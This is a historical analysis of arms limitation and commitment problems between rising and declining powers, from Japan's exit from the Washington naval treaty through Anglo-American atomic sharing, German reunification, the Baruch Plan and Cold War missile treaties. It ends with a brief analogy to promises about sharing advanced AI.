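The remaining obstacles to arms limitation are other countries and domestic politics. A state that scraps ships to satisfy one rival has fewer to use against another. In a model with three states, Chadefaux shows that this weakness can make war rational even when every state can bargain over its strength. At home, voters, soldiers or politicians may value weapons for their prestige, and a new government may abandon limits its predecessor accepted.

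### Why Japan left

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. It walked out of a new naval conference in London in January 1936, and the treaty's limits expired at the end of that year. Japan had been bound by the same rules as Britain and the United States, and its ships were just as easy to count and just as slow to build. These features kept its departure from being a surprise but could not prevent it.

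Economic strength does not explain the decision either. Japan had much more to lose than Britain from an unlimited naval race with the United States, which had made the treaty attractive to Katō Tomosaburō. But others in his navy drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The president of the Naval Staff College, who advised the Japanese delegation in Washington, represented officers who believed that war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as fully as possible. These officers had little reason to value a treaty meant to prevent that war.

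Japanese politics at the time favoured this view. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the London treaty in 1930, and right-wing politicians and the army treated this as a betrayal of Japan's growing influence. A gunman shot him later that year. Opponents of the treaties in Britain and the United States complained about them but did not shoot the leaders who signed. Chadefaux uses the attack on Hamaguchi as his example of this domestic obstacle.

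The stakes also differed. Britain and the United States had settled their borders, and neither wanted land that the other held. Japan wanted control over parts of China, and its army seized Manchuria in 1931. The treaties limited the ships Japan could use to press its claims but did not settle those claims. In terms of Powell's model, they reduced the shift in power but not the value of what was in dispute.

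Ending the Anglo-Japanese alliance made the commitment problem harder to manage. Christopher Hall writes that many people in Britain and its empire thought their position in East Asia would be secure only while the alliance lasted. Britain gave it up to satisfy the United States and got no equally strong tie in return. This resembles Chadefaux's problem with three states, although Britain lost an ally rather than a fleet. Churchill thought the risk was small. He argued that Japan "cannot menace our vital security" and that leaders on both sides would recoil from war, as the International Churchill Society records. He was wrong about Japan, which attacked British colonies in December 1941.

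The treaties also steered competition towards weapons they limited less strictly. The Washington treaty let each navy turn two battleship or battlecruiser hulls into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. According to a U.S. Navy history, carrier allowances were mostly unused while battleship allowances were nearly full. Two of the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, had begun as a battlecruiser and a battleship that Japan could not complete under the treaty. Hall concludes that the system broke down partly because it did not cover every region or kind of weapon.

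Britain and the United States did not start a naval race with each other after the limits expired. In 1936 they had signed another treaty in London, with France, agreeing to exchange information about the ships they were building. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, again gives the dangers of naval competition as a reason for agreement. By then, Hall finds, hostility between Britain and the United States was fading because both faced threats from elsewhere. The tonnage limits probably mattered most between 1921 and 1930, when officials in London and Washington still took the possibility of war between their countries seriously.

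## American leadership replaces British through alliance and debt, 1940–1958

When France fell in June 1940, Britain lost its main ally against Germany. It needed American ships, food and weapons to keep fighting, and it was running out of dollars to pay for them. Over the next eighteen years the United States took Britain's place as the leading naval and financial power. Britain disliked many of the terms of American support, but refusing them would have risked defeat during the war or bankruptcy after it.

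Powell's model suggests why this last stage carried so little danger of war between Britain and the United States. Britain, already fighting Germany, had almost no chance of beating its main supplier, so the American odds of winning could hardly rise. A rising state that already has a 90 percent chance of winning can gain at most 10 percentage points, which is too small a shift to cause war between patient states, even if fighting would destroy only a tenth of the benefits. Britain could still fear the demands of a stronger United States, but it could no longer escape them by fighting.

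### Bases, supplies and a trade clause

In September 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt gave Britain fifty old destroyers. The United States received 99-year leases on sites for bases in Newfoundland, Bermuda, British Guiana and several Caribbean islands. Churchill, now prime minister, also assured the United States that Britain would not surrender or sink its fleet if Germany overran the country. American forces moved into waters from which Britain had brought its own warships home after 1904.

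By early 1941 Britain had spent most of its gold and dollars. The Lend-Lease Act, which Congress passed that March, let the president supply Britain without immediate payment. In return, Britain signed an agreement in February 1942 whose seventh article committed both countries to work towards ending discrimination in trade. The Americans wanted to end imperial preference, the lower tariffs that members of the British Empire charged one another. British ministers resisted, and Roosevelt assured Churchill that signing would not commit Britain in advance to abolishing the system.

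Lend-Lease also gave American officials a reason to question how Britain used its own factories. In a 1944 memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, a presidential adviser complained that the British wanted American munitions while they converted many of their own plants to consumer production, much of it for export. President Harry Truman ended Lend-Lease in August 1945, days after Japan agreed to surrender. Britain then had to pay for its imports before its exports had recovered.

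### The dollar and the pound

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design a postwar monetary system. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, had proposed an international bank with its own currency that would press countries to correct trade surpluses as well as deficits. The United States expected to run the largest surplus and preferred a fund with fixed contributions. The conference largely followed the American plan and created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank. Members' votes depended mainly on their contributions, so the United States had by far the largest share.

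Keynes went to Washington in the autumn of 1945 hoping for a gift or an interest-free loan. He came back with a $3.75 billion loan at 2 percent interest, repayable over fifty years. The Senate took up the loan as a measure to carry out the Bretton Woods Agreements Act (Congressional Record, 1946). One condition required Britain to soon let foreigners exchange the pounds they earned in trade for dollars.

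Britain made the pound convertible into dollars on 15 July 1947, as its American loan required, and holders of pounds rushed to exchange them. After five weeks the government suspended convertibility, with most of the loan already gone. The American Treasury accepted the suspension, although it broke the loan's terms. Britain went on repaying the loan until December 2006.

### Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint

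The political scientist John Ikenberry argues that a state can make its power acceptable by limiting how it uses that power, which he calls strategic restraint. A country that comes out of a great war much stronger than the others can dominate them, abandon them, or offer them a bargain in which it works through institutions that restrain it and they accept its leadership.

The leading state gains from the bargain because rules made while it is strongest can go on serving it after others catch up, and because states that have consented to its leadership need less policing. The weaker states get some protection against both domination and abandonment. Standing institutions let them argue with the leader before it acts, and a democratic leader's government is open enough for them to follow and lobby. Schake cites Ikenberry and Daniel Deudney's version of this argument, in which "co-binding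 security institutions" and an American government open to outside influence made American dominance less onerous than earlier kinds.

The theory is persuasive only if the United States would have lost something by leaving. The same condition applied to the binding institutions added to Powell's model earlier.

NATO, the alliance that twelve states formed in April 1949, fits the theory well. British governments had feared that the Americans would go home, as they had after the First World War. Under the treaty, each member promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, though each would decide for itself what help to give. American troops and an American supreme commander in Europe made the promise harder to abandon. For Britain, however, the alliance mainly addressed the fear of abandonment, and it gave the allies no veto over what the United States did elsewhere. (It also helped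 bind West Germany, whose recovery alarmed its neighbours.)

The economic record also offers some support. The United States tolerated the 1947 suspension, let a reduced form of imperial preference survive, and from 1948 gave Britain the largest share of Marshall Plan aid for European recovery. But the United States wanted a solvent Britain beside it against the Soviet Union, and would have had reason to be generous without any institutions. These cases therefore cannot separate the effect of the institutions from that of a common enemy. A better test is a case in which the United States wanted something that Britain did not want to give.

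### Suez

In July 1956 Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of Egypt, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, which gave them an excuse to intervene. Their troops landed in early November without American agreement.

President Dwight Eisenhower's government condemned the invasion at the United Nations and refused to help Britain as investors sold pounds. Britain's gold and dollar reserves fell by about $280 million in November. Britain needed to draw on the IMF, and the United States would not support the request until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain halted its advance on 6 November and promised in early December to leave. The IMF then made $1.3 billion available.

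The IMF was part of the bargain that made American power tolerable, but in 1956 it gave the United States a way to coerce Britain, which had helped design it. NATO did not protect Britain from this pressure. The Suez Canal route was among the vital interests Parham lists to explain why Britain could safely give way in the Americas around 1900, yet half a century later the United States forced Britain out of the canal.

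Ikenberry's argument still holds in a weaker form. At Suez, the United States used money and votes to stop an attack on a third country, and never threatened to fight Britain. A review of Schake's book in the American magazine Providence treats Suez as a possible end point of the transition, but adds that Britain had by then lived for years in a world America had made. Schake concludes that the United States disappointed Britain as leader because it remade the international rules to match its own domestic principles. American support for self-determination, for example, foreshadowed the break-up of the British Empire.

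### The promise to share the bomb

Britain at first led the United States in research on an atomic bomb. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, and in October Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or even do it jointly. Churchill did not reply until December, and the two programmes stayed separate. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should offer a merger while it still had something to contribute.

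The Americans had moved ahead in atomic research, and in the winter of 1942–43 they stopped sharing most of what they knew with the British. The International Churchill Society (2013) quotes Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, as saying that information should go to those who could use it "now in the furtherance of the war effort". Roosevelt reluctantly agreed to honour his earlier promises to Churchill, but nothing had changed by the time the two leaders met at Quebec in August 1943.

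In 1943 the United States and Britain signed a secret agreement at Quebec, printed in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent. Britain let the American president decide its share of any commercial advantages after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work.

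The promise of "full and effective" exchange of information covered only scientific research. For the design and operation of large plants, which Britain would need to make its own bombs, the committee would arrange exchanges only where they helped to finish the project as early as possible. This gave Britain no clear claim to that information after the war.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and initialled a memorandum stating that full atomic collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" should continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated text. Churchill sent a photograph of it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, with a covering note now published as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Roosevelt's own copy turned up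 years later among his naval aide's papers. Someone had apparently misfiled it because the project's code name, Tube Alloys, sounded like ships' boilers or guns.

The consent clause, at least, worked during the war. On 4 July 1945 the British representative formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan.

### How the promise lapsed

In November 1945 Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King of Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, later described what followed in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Negotiators drafted an agreement to replace the Quebec Agreement, but the Americans pointed out that they might have to register it with the United Nations, which would make it public. Britain then announced that it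 would build reactors to make plutonium. American officials doubted that they should help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack.

In the spring of 1946 Truman told Attlee that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant supplying designs for plants. Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to help in resuming it. According to Acheson's (1946) *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, Attlee asked Mackenzie King to support the British reading, but King declined.

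By then Truman had promised the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg that no atomic secrets would leave the country until a full security system was in place. Time's *international safety in a package* reported that he made this promise after a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945. He could hardly keep it and also cooperate fully with Britain. If he broke it, Vandenberg could turn senators against his foreign policy, while Attlee could only complain if Britain did not get full cooperation.

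In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress prohibited the sharing of a broad class of atomic information with any foreign country. The act is usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The senators on McMahon's committee had argued for months about whether civilians or soldiers should control the bomb, but Time's *All Over Again* reported that they agreed the United States should keep the secret.

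Churchill later blamed the McMahon Act on the concealment of the wartime agreements. In January 1952 he showed the text of the Quebec Agreement to Senator McMahon, who told him that the Act would never have passed if the senators had seen it. Churchill repeated this to Parliament in April 1954 (Hansard 1954) and blamed Attlee for not confronting the Americans with the document. Attlee answered that the American administration had been ready to keep its word until the Senate prevented it.

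Neither account fits the order of events. Truman refused to share plant designs more than three months before he signed the Act, so the Senate did not stop a willing president. Churchill also had a motive for his version. University of Toronto Libraries' *Origins of the Draft History* describes him promoting a history of the wartime cooperation to persuade Congress to revise the Act. When a congressional committee learned of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, its members were furious that Britain had a veto over the American bomb, so earlier disclosure might only have started the quarrel sooner.

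Secrecy weakened the promise in another way. Hansard records Churchill's admission that neither country's legislature had ratified the agreement, because neither knew about it. His own War Cabinet never learned the details. In 1900 Britain had seen the Senate rewrite a canal treaty that the secretary of state had signed. In 1943 Britain relied on a document that the Senate had never seen, and afterwards it could not publicly accuse the Americans of breaking the agreement.

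### What the uranium bought

Britain still had uranium that the United States needed. The two countries had divided new ore equally since 1946, and by late 1947 Britain held about 3,200 tons that it could not yet use. The American bomb programme was short of ore, so the Americans reopened negotiations.

In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Robert Lovett told a congressional committee that the atomic talks with Britain had gone well. The British delegates had orders not to give up "a single pound" of their uranium stock. The Americans told them that nobody in the West could feel secure if American bomb production suffered, and the delegates consulted at home and returned ready to settle. The United States would get all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and most of Britain's idle stock, and Britain would give up its veto on using the bomb. In exchange,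 the Americans agreed to share information in nine limited areas, and even there Lovett expected to "learn more than we give".

The new arrangement of 7 January 1948 was an informal minute, which Lovett's lawyers said did not need Senate approval. It limited cooperation to what each country's laws allowed, so the McMahon Act continued to apply.

The uranium deal helps to show why the original promise failed. Both sides kept cooperating on ore, which the United States needed from month to month, but stopped cooperating on plant designs, where by 1946 nearly all the benefit would have gone to Britain. Attlee complained of this difference. Britain had made its contribution early, in research and in scientists sent to the American project, and could not take it back. American officials also worried about security, especially after a Soviet defector's evidence led to the conviction of Alan Nunn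 May, a British physicist, for espionage, but they still wanted what Britain had to offer.

### Why Britain accepted the loss

British ministers did object. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (1947), Ambassador Douglas reported that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had spoken candidly of a feeling in London that the United States had not kept the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. But Bevin made no threat, and in the same conversation he agreed to an American request on another atomic matter.

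Debt is part of the explanation. In the spring of 1946, while Attlee and Truman argued over what they had signed, Congress was deciding whether to approve the British loan. In January 1948 it had not yet voted on the Marshall Plan. The timing alone doesn't prove that money kept Britain quiet, but the pending votes gave ministers a strong reason to avoid a public quarrel.

The British also did not expect the Americans to use the bomb against them. They feared the Soviet Union, and Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that the American lead in atomic bombs had given Britain "a passage through eight anxious and troublous years". Britain lost money, time and influence because of the broken promise, but the American monopoly also protected it. A declining state that had feared the holder of the bomb would have faced a much worse commitment problem.

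Influence was the more lasting loss. American bombers were using British airfields, which made Britain a likely target in any war with the Soviet Union. *Memorandum by Senator Brien McMahon to the President* notes that Churchill thought this entitled Britain to a powerful voice in any decision to launch an atomic attack. In 1954 he admitted that Britain had no agreement giving it "any form of joint authority". He also said that the first authoritative account of the American hydrogen test of November 1952 came fifteen months later, in a congressman's speech in Chicago.

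### Renewed sharing in 1958

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb and tested one in October 1952. It first successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched *Sputnik*, the first artificial satellite, and alarmed Americans about their own technical lead. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, a condition only Britain met. On 3 July the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information and became the basis of a lasting partnership.

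By 1958, sharing nuclear technology gave away much less than it would have in 1946, because Britain could already make the weapons and had results of its own to trade. The agreement also had legal backing that the wartime promises lacked, since Congress had changed the law before the president's officials signed. The United States thus withheld the technology when it would have helped Britain most, and shared it after Britain had paid to develop its own.

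Friendly relations should have made the American promise to share atomic information easy to keep. It failed because, by the time Britain needed the information, the Americans no longer needed Britain's help to build the bomb, and the people who could block the exchange had never agreed to it. The case does not show that such promises always fail, because the partners were friendly and the American reasons for secrecy were partly sound. A promise to share advanced AI would face the same risk if one partner handed over its contribution years before the other had to deliver. The weaker partner has more leverage if it makes a continuing contribution that it can withhold, as Britain could withhold its uranium, although in 1948 even that secured only a limited exchange.

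## Germany and the Soviet Union after 1945

By 1945 Germany had invaded France three times in 75 years, and the French expected German industry to recover. The United States worried instead about the Soviet Union, which already had the largest army in Europe and was trying to build an atomic bomb. Only the United States had the bomb at the time.

West Germany's neighbours protected themselves with shared institutions, limits on German weapons and the presence of American troops. The United States and the Soviet Union had almost nothing of this kind until the 1970s, and peace between them came to depend on how much a nuclear war would destroy.

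### Pooling coal and steel

The victors of the First World War had limited Germany's army, and Hitler had ignored the limits. Chadefaux sees the coal and steel plan as a response to that failure. Its founders wanted to supervise the industries that produce weapons, so they could catch a shift in power before it began.

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under one High Authority. Other European countries could join. He said this would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible" (European Union, *Schuman Declaration May 1950*).

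France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in Paris in April 1951. Coal and steel would cross their borders free of customs duty, and mills in every member country could buy on the same terms. The members of the Community's High Authority had to act independently of the governments that appointed them. They could demand information about output and investment, make binding decisions and fine firms that broke the rules.

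West Germany had its own reason to accept Schuman's plan. Since 1949 an international body had decided how much coal and steel from the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, would be exported. Schuman offered to replace these controls, which applied only to Germany, with rules that also bound French mills. France gave up some freedom over its own industry and gained secure access to Ruhr coal.

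Calling war "materially impossible" was an exaggeration. As Chadefaux concedes, the Authority had no physical means of enforcing its decisions, so a German government bent on war could have taken over the country's mills. But monitoring gave early warning, and the rules were precise enough that a government could hardly claim to have broken them repeatedly by accident. The arrangement also let the German economy grow.

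The founders of the European Coal and Steel Community had commercial aims too, including a protected market. Chadefaux takes their choice of coal and steel, rather than agriculture, as evidence that they also cared about security. By the 1950s, however, a country's military power depended increasingly on nuclear weapons, which the Community's High Authority did not supervise.

### A German army without German bombs

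In June 1950 North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded South Korea, and the United States began pressing for West German soldiers to help defend Europe. France proposed a European army that would absorb German units, but in August 1954 the French parliament rejected the resulting treaty.

In October 1954 the Western governments signed agreements in Paris that allowed West Germany to have its own army and join NATO. Its combat forces would serve under NATO's American commander. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The country also joined the Western European Union, an alliance with Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The union capped its continental members' forces and had an agency to check their weapons. Raising a cap required every member's consent, so France could veto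 a larger German army.

Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent. It could bring them home against its partners' wishes only in exceptional cases, such as an emergency overseas. This gave the French a check on German rearmament and some assurance that they would not face Germany alone.

The nuclear pledge covered only weapons made on German soil. In 1957 and 1958 the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy discussed developing nuclear weapons together, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and ended the project. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. American nuclear weapons on its territory, which remained in American custody, gave it less reason to want its own.

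### The terms of reunification

After the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, Chancellor Helmut Kohl proposed steps towards uniting West and East Germany, which alarmed French and British leaders. The Belfer Center's case file quotes the French ambassador in West Germany warning of "a Europe dominated by Germany". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told President George H. W. Bush she feared the Germans would "get in peace what Hitler could not get in war". President François Mitterrand of France considered military and even nuclear cooperation with Britain as a counterweight.

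Like the declining states in Fearon's theory, Thatcher feared the terms that a stronger Germany could obtain without fighting. Britain and France still held the legal rights over Germany as a whole that they had gained in 1945, but they could not easily use them to stop a reunification that most Germans wanted and the United States supported.

The two German states signed the *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1991) with France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union in Moscow on 12 September 1990. The treaty made the existing borders final and required Germany to confirm its border with Poland in a separate treaty, give up all territorial claims, and remove from its constitution the article under which other parts of Germany could join.

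The two German governments renounced making, possessing or controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a broader pledge than Adenauer's. West Germany promised to cut the united country's forces to 370,000 within three to four years, with no more than 345,000 in the army and air force. West Germany alone then had nearly half a million troops. The cuts would begin when a treaty limiting conventional forces across Europe took effect.

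The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its troops from eastern Germany by the end of 1994. Until they left, only German units outside NATO's command could serve there. After that, German units assigned to NATO could move in, but foreign troops and nuclear weapons could not. The German government would settle any dispute over the word "deployed" in this rule, taking the other signatories' security into account.

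Legally, the troop limit was only a German statement, of which the four wartime allies "take note". The treaty made it stronger by linking the Soviet withdrawal to the German cuts, so Moscow still had an army in Germany while the cuts took place. Britain had no such leverage over the United States in 1946, because it had already handed over its atomic research. But the Soviet army would be gone after 1994, and the four powers had already given up their legal rights over Germany.

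Moscow at first opposed NATO membership for a united Germany. American officials argued that a neutral Germany might feel it needed its own nuclear weapons, while one inside NATO would not. By the summer of 1990 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had accepted membership, and Germany promised him about 15 billion marks in aid and credit, mainly to help house the returning Soviet soldiers. The treaty does not name NATO but preserves united Germany's right to belong to alliances.

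Monetary union addressed the fear of German economic influence. In the 1980s West Germany's central bank in effect set interest rates for much of Western Europe, because other countries tied their currencies to the mark. A single currency would give France a vote on those rates. A committee under Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, had published a plan in April 1989, before the Wall opened. That December Kohl agreed to formal negotiations, which led to the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and the euro in 1999. Reunification therefore sped up a project already under way, so the claim that Kohl traded the mark for unity is too simple.

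A shared currency is hard to reverse, so it bound Germany more firmly than a promise to consult its neighbours would have. It did not weaken Germany. According to the Belfer Center, Germany has since become the leading voice in Europe's economy and its central bank, often with French and British support.

### American troops and French and British bombs

The Belfer Center credits Germany's peaceful rise mainly to German leaders, who sought integration with former enemies and chose not to build armed forces to match their economy. It adds that the American military presence undoubtedly influenced that choice.

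These causes are hard to separate because they operated together, but events after 1990 help distinguish them. The United States cut its forces in Europe from more than 300,000 in the late 1980s to about 100,000 in the mid-1990s. If American troops had been holding back a Germany that wanted to rearm, it should have begun rearming after these cuts. Instead, by the 2010s its forces had shrunk to about 180,000, less than half the limit it had accepted. Germany had come to prefer restraint, though it still had an American guarantee, without which it might have wanted a larger army.

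Nuclear weapons also protected Britain and France. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, so a German government that invaded either would have risked losing its own cities. By 1990 neither country had to fear for its survival, however much the German economy grew. France had no bomb in the early 1950s, so the American troops and the controls on German arms probably mattered most then. Nuclear weapons could not address Thatcher's and Mitterrand's worry about German influence, so the governments also bargained over Europe's institutions and currency.

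### The Baruch Plan

In 1945 the United States faced an unusually severe commitment problem. American officials expected the Soviet Union to build its first nuclear weapon within a few years, which is the kind of sudden jump in power that Chadefaux says states cannot easily bargain over in small steps.

One possible remedy was to prevent anyone from having the bomb. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and could inspect any country. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No state could use its Security Council veto to block punishment for a violation.

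The American plan put controls first, but the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs before introducing controls. He also rejected any limit on the Security Council veto. In December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

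Neither side could trust the other to carry out the later steps. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would still have known how to build more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether anyone was secretly building them. Battleships had been easier to limit because navies could scrap them at the same pace and governments could see new ones under construction.

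The plan might have failed even with better timing. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he probably would not have stopped. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### The argument for striking first

Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic force. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) traces the idea to the theory of air power, which held that the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories first, since no defence could stop every bomber. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official study of the bombing of Japan, wrote that an enemy commits an act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". By that definition, a rising state could provoke an attack by arming.

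The idea of preventive war reached President Truman. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Island reported that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The American Joint Chiefs of Staff forwarded the report to the White House and marked the passages on preventive war for Truman's attention. They told him that the choice was political, and they did not argue against the idea.

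In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said publicly that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him as head of the Air War College. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile warns that Truman read later ideas about deterrence back into these years, when planners were mainly thinking about how to win. But Anderson's removal shows that open advocacy of preventive war was already unacceptable in 1950.

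American leaders also had practical reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. In 1949 a military committee studied an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. It expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but not to break the population's will, and thought it might even unite the Soviet people. In Holloway's summary, the committee concluded that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe at the start of a war. An attack would probably have begun a long war on the territory of the allies the United States wanted to protect.

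After the Soviet atomic test, the United States seemed to have less time to respond. *NSC 68* (1950), the National Security Council's secret review of American strategy, warned that Americans, at the height of their strength, stood "in their deepest peril." But it rejected preventive war and recommended a large military build-up.

President Eisenhower raised the question again in his 1953 letter about the cost of deterrence, which Powell quotes, asking whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. That summer he had three teams of officials argue for different strategies in an exercise called Project Solarium. One team argued in its report, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs, Volume II*, that a more confident policy could break up the Soviet threat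 "without recourse to general war". If this was right, the United States could expect its position to improve without fighting, which is a reason for a declining state to wait in Slantchev's model.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) were less confident. In June they told the secretary of defense that Soviet forces would neutralise American atomic superiority before the end of the decade. They wanted the West to press its demands "while the United States still holds atomic superiority" and to convince Moscow that refusal would endanger the Soviet regime. They did not propose an attack but advised against further negotiation until Soviet behaviour changed.

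Their plan had the same weakness as any bargain with a rising state. They wanted lasting settlements from a government that, by their own account, broke its agreements, and that would have less reason to comply once American superiority had gone. They had no faith in inspection, because they thought the closed Soviet border would make it worthless. They could accept only actions that were hard to reverse, including freeing the countries of Eastern Europe, pulling Soviet forces back to the Soviet border and removing the Iron Curtain.

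Eisenhower told reporters in August 1954 that he considered preventive war impossible because it would leave cities in ruins. The basic security policy he approved in January 1955 ruled it out. A later National Security Council report called preventive war unacceptable to both the United States and its main allies, and named a verified arms control agreement as one alternative.

Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain American restraint before 1949, when the Soviet Union had no bomb, and explains only part of it for several years afterwards. The United States had a temporary advantage and expected a large shift in power against it, the conditions in which war is most likely in Powell's model. It probably held back mainly because it doubted that an atomic attack would bring a quick victory. Moral objections, the need for allies and the hope that containment would work also encouraged restraint.

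### Verified limits on missiles

Soviet power kept growing after the argument over preventive war ended. The Belfer Center reports that official Soviet figures showed growth of about 7 percent a year between 1950 and 1970. Paul Samuelson projected in his widely used economics textbook that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one by the mid-1980s. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was already ahead in military spending and iron and steel production.

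By the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough missiles to destroy the other even after suffering an attack, and they used the talks to try to preserve this ability on both sides. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in May 1972, allowed each side only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

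Limiting defences can make countries safer, because a country that could block retaliation would have less to lose by attacking. The treaty therefore kept the expected damage from war high for both sides, whereas the Washington naval treaty had tried to limit shifts in relative strength.

Each side checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide what they were building. This avoided the problem that had worried the Joint Chiefs in 1954, because satellites did not need Soviet permission to cross the border. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile. The 1972 agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries built missiles that carried several. The two governments signed a second SALT agreement in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the Senate never approved it. Both sides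 still broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post outside one of its missile factories. Chadefaux cites the treaty as an example of states easing a commitment problem by bargaining over their weapons. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

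### Moscow gives ground

By the time of the INF treaty, the Soviet Union was the declining state. Its economy had slowed, and its leaders were struggling to pay for both the military and their people's needs. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men in two years without asking for anything in return. Chadefaux, citing the political scientist Andrew Kydd, writes that this made a surprise attack almost impossible. Chadefaux places all the cuts in Eastern Europe, but the figure covered the whole Soviet military. The promise to withdraw six tank divisions, with about 5,000 tanks, from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary was more telling for NATO.

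Gorbachev's tank cuts were a credible signal, since a government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. In 1989 he also let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. By the end of 1994 Russian troops had left Germany and the former Soviet allies, so Moscow had done much of what the U.S. Joint Chiefs had listed in 1954 as proof of a real change.

Nuclear weapons gave Soviet leaders less reason to start a war before their position worsened. A shrinking economy did not quickly change the likely outcome of a nuclear war, so the military odds shifted much less than the balance of wealth. The arsenal also made it safer for Gorbachev to give up territory and tanks, because it made a later invasion of the Soviet Union unlikely.

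Gorbachev's belief that the West would not attack, the cost of the arms race and the empire, and the need for Western credit explain why he conceded so much better than deterrence does. Nobody could have forced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union out of East Germany. Other Soviet leaders might have held on longer and used force to do it.

### How destructive a war has to be

Powell's condition for war between patient states is D(1 − d) > d, where D is the shift in the odds and d is the share of the benefits that fighting would destroy. No shift can meet this condition if d is at least one half. By the late 1950s, leaders on both sides thought nuclear war would destroy far more than half. In a record held by the National Security Archive, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said that a nuclear exchange could make the whole Northern Hemisphere uninhabitable. The encyclopedia article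 *Arms Control* quotes a Soviet rebuke to the Chinese communists in 1963: "The atomic bomb does not respect the class principle."

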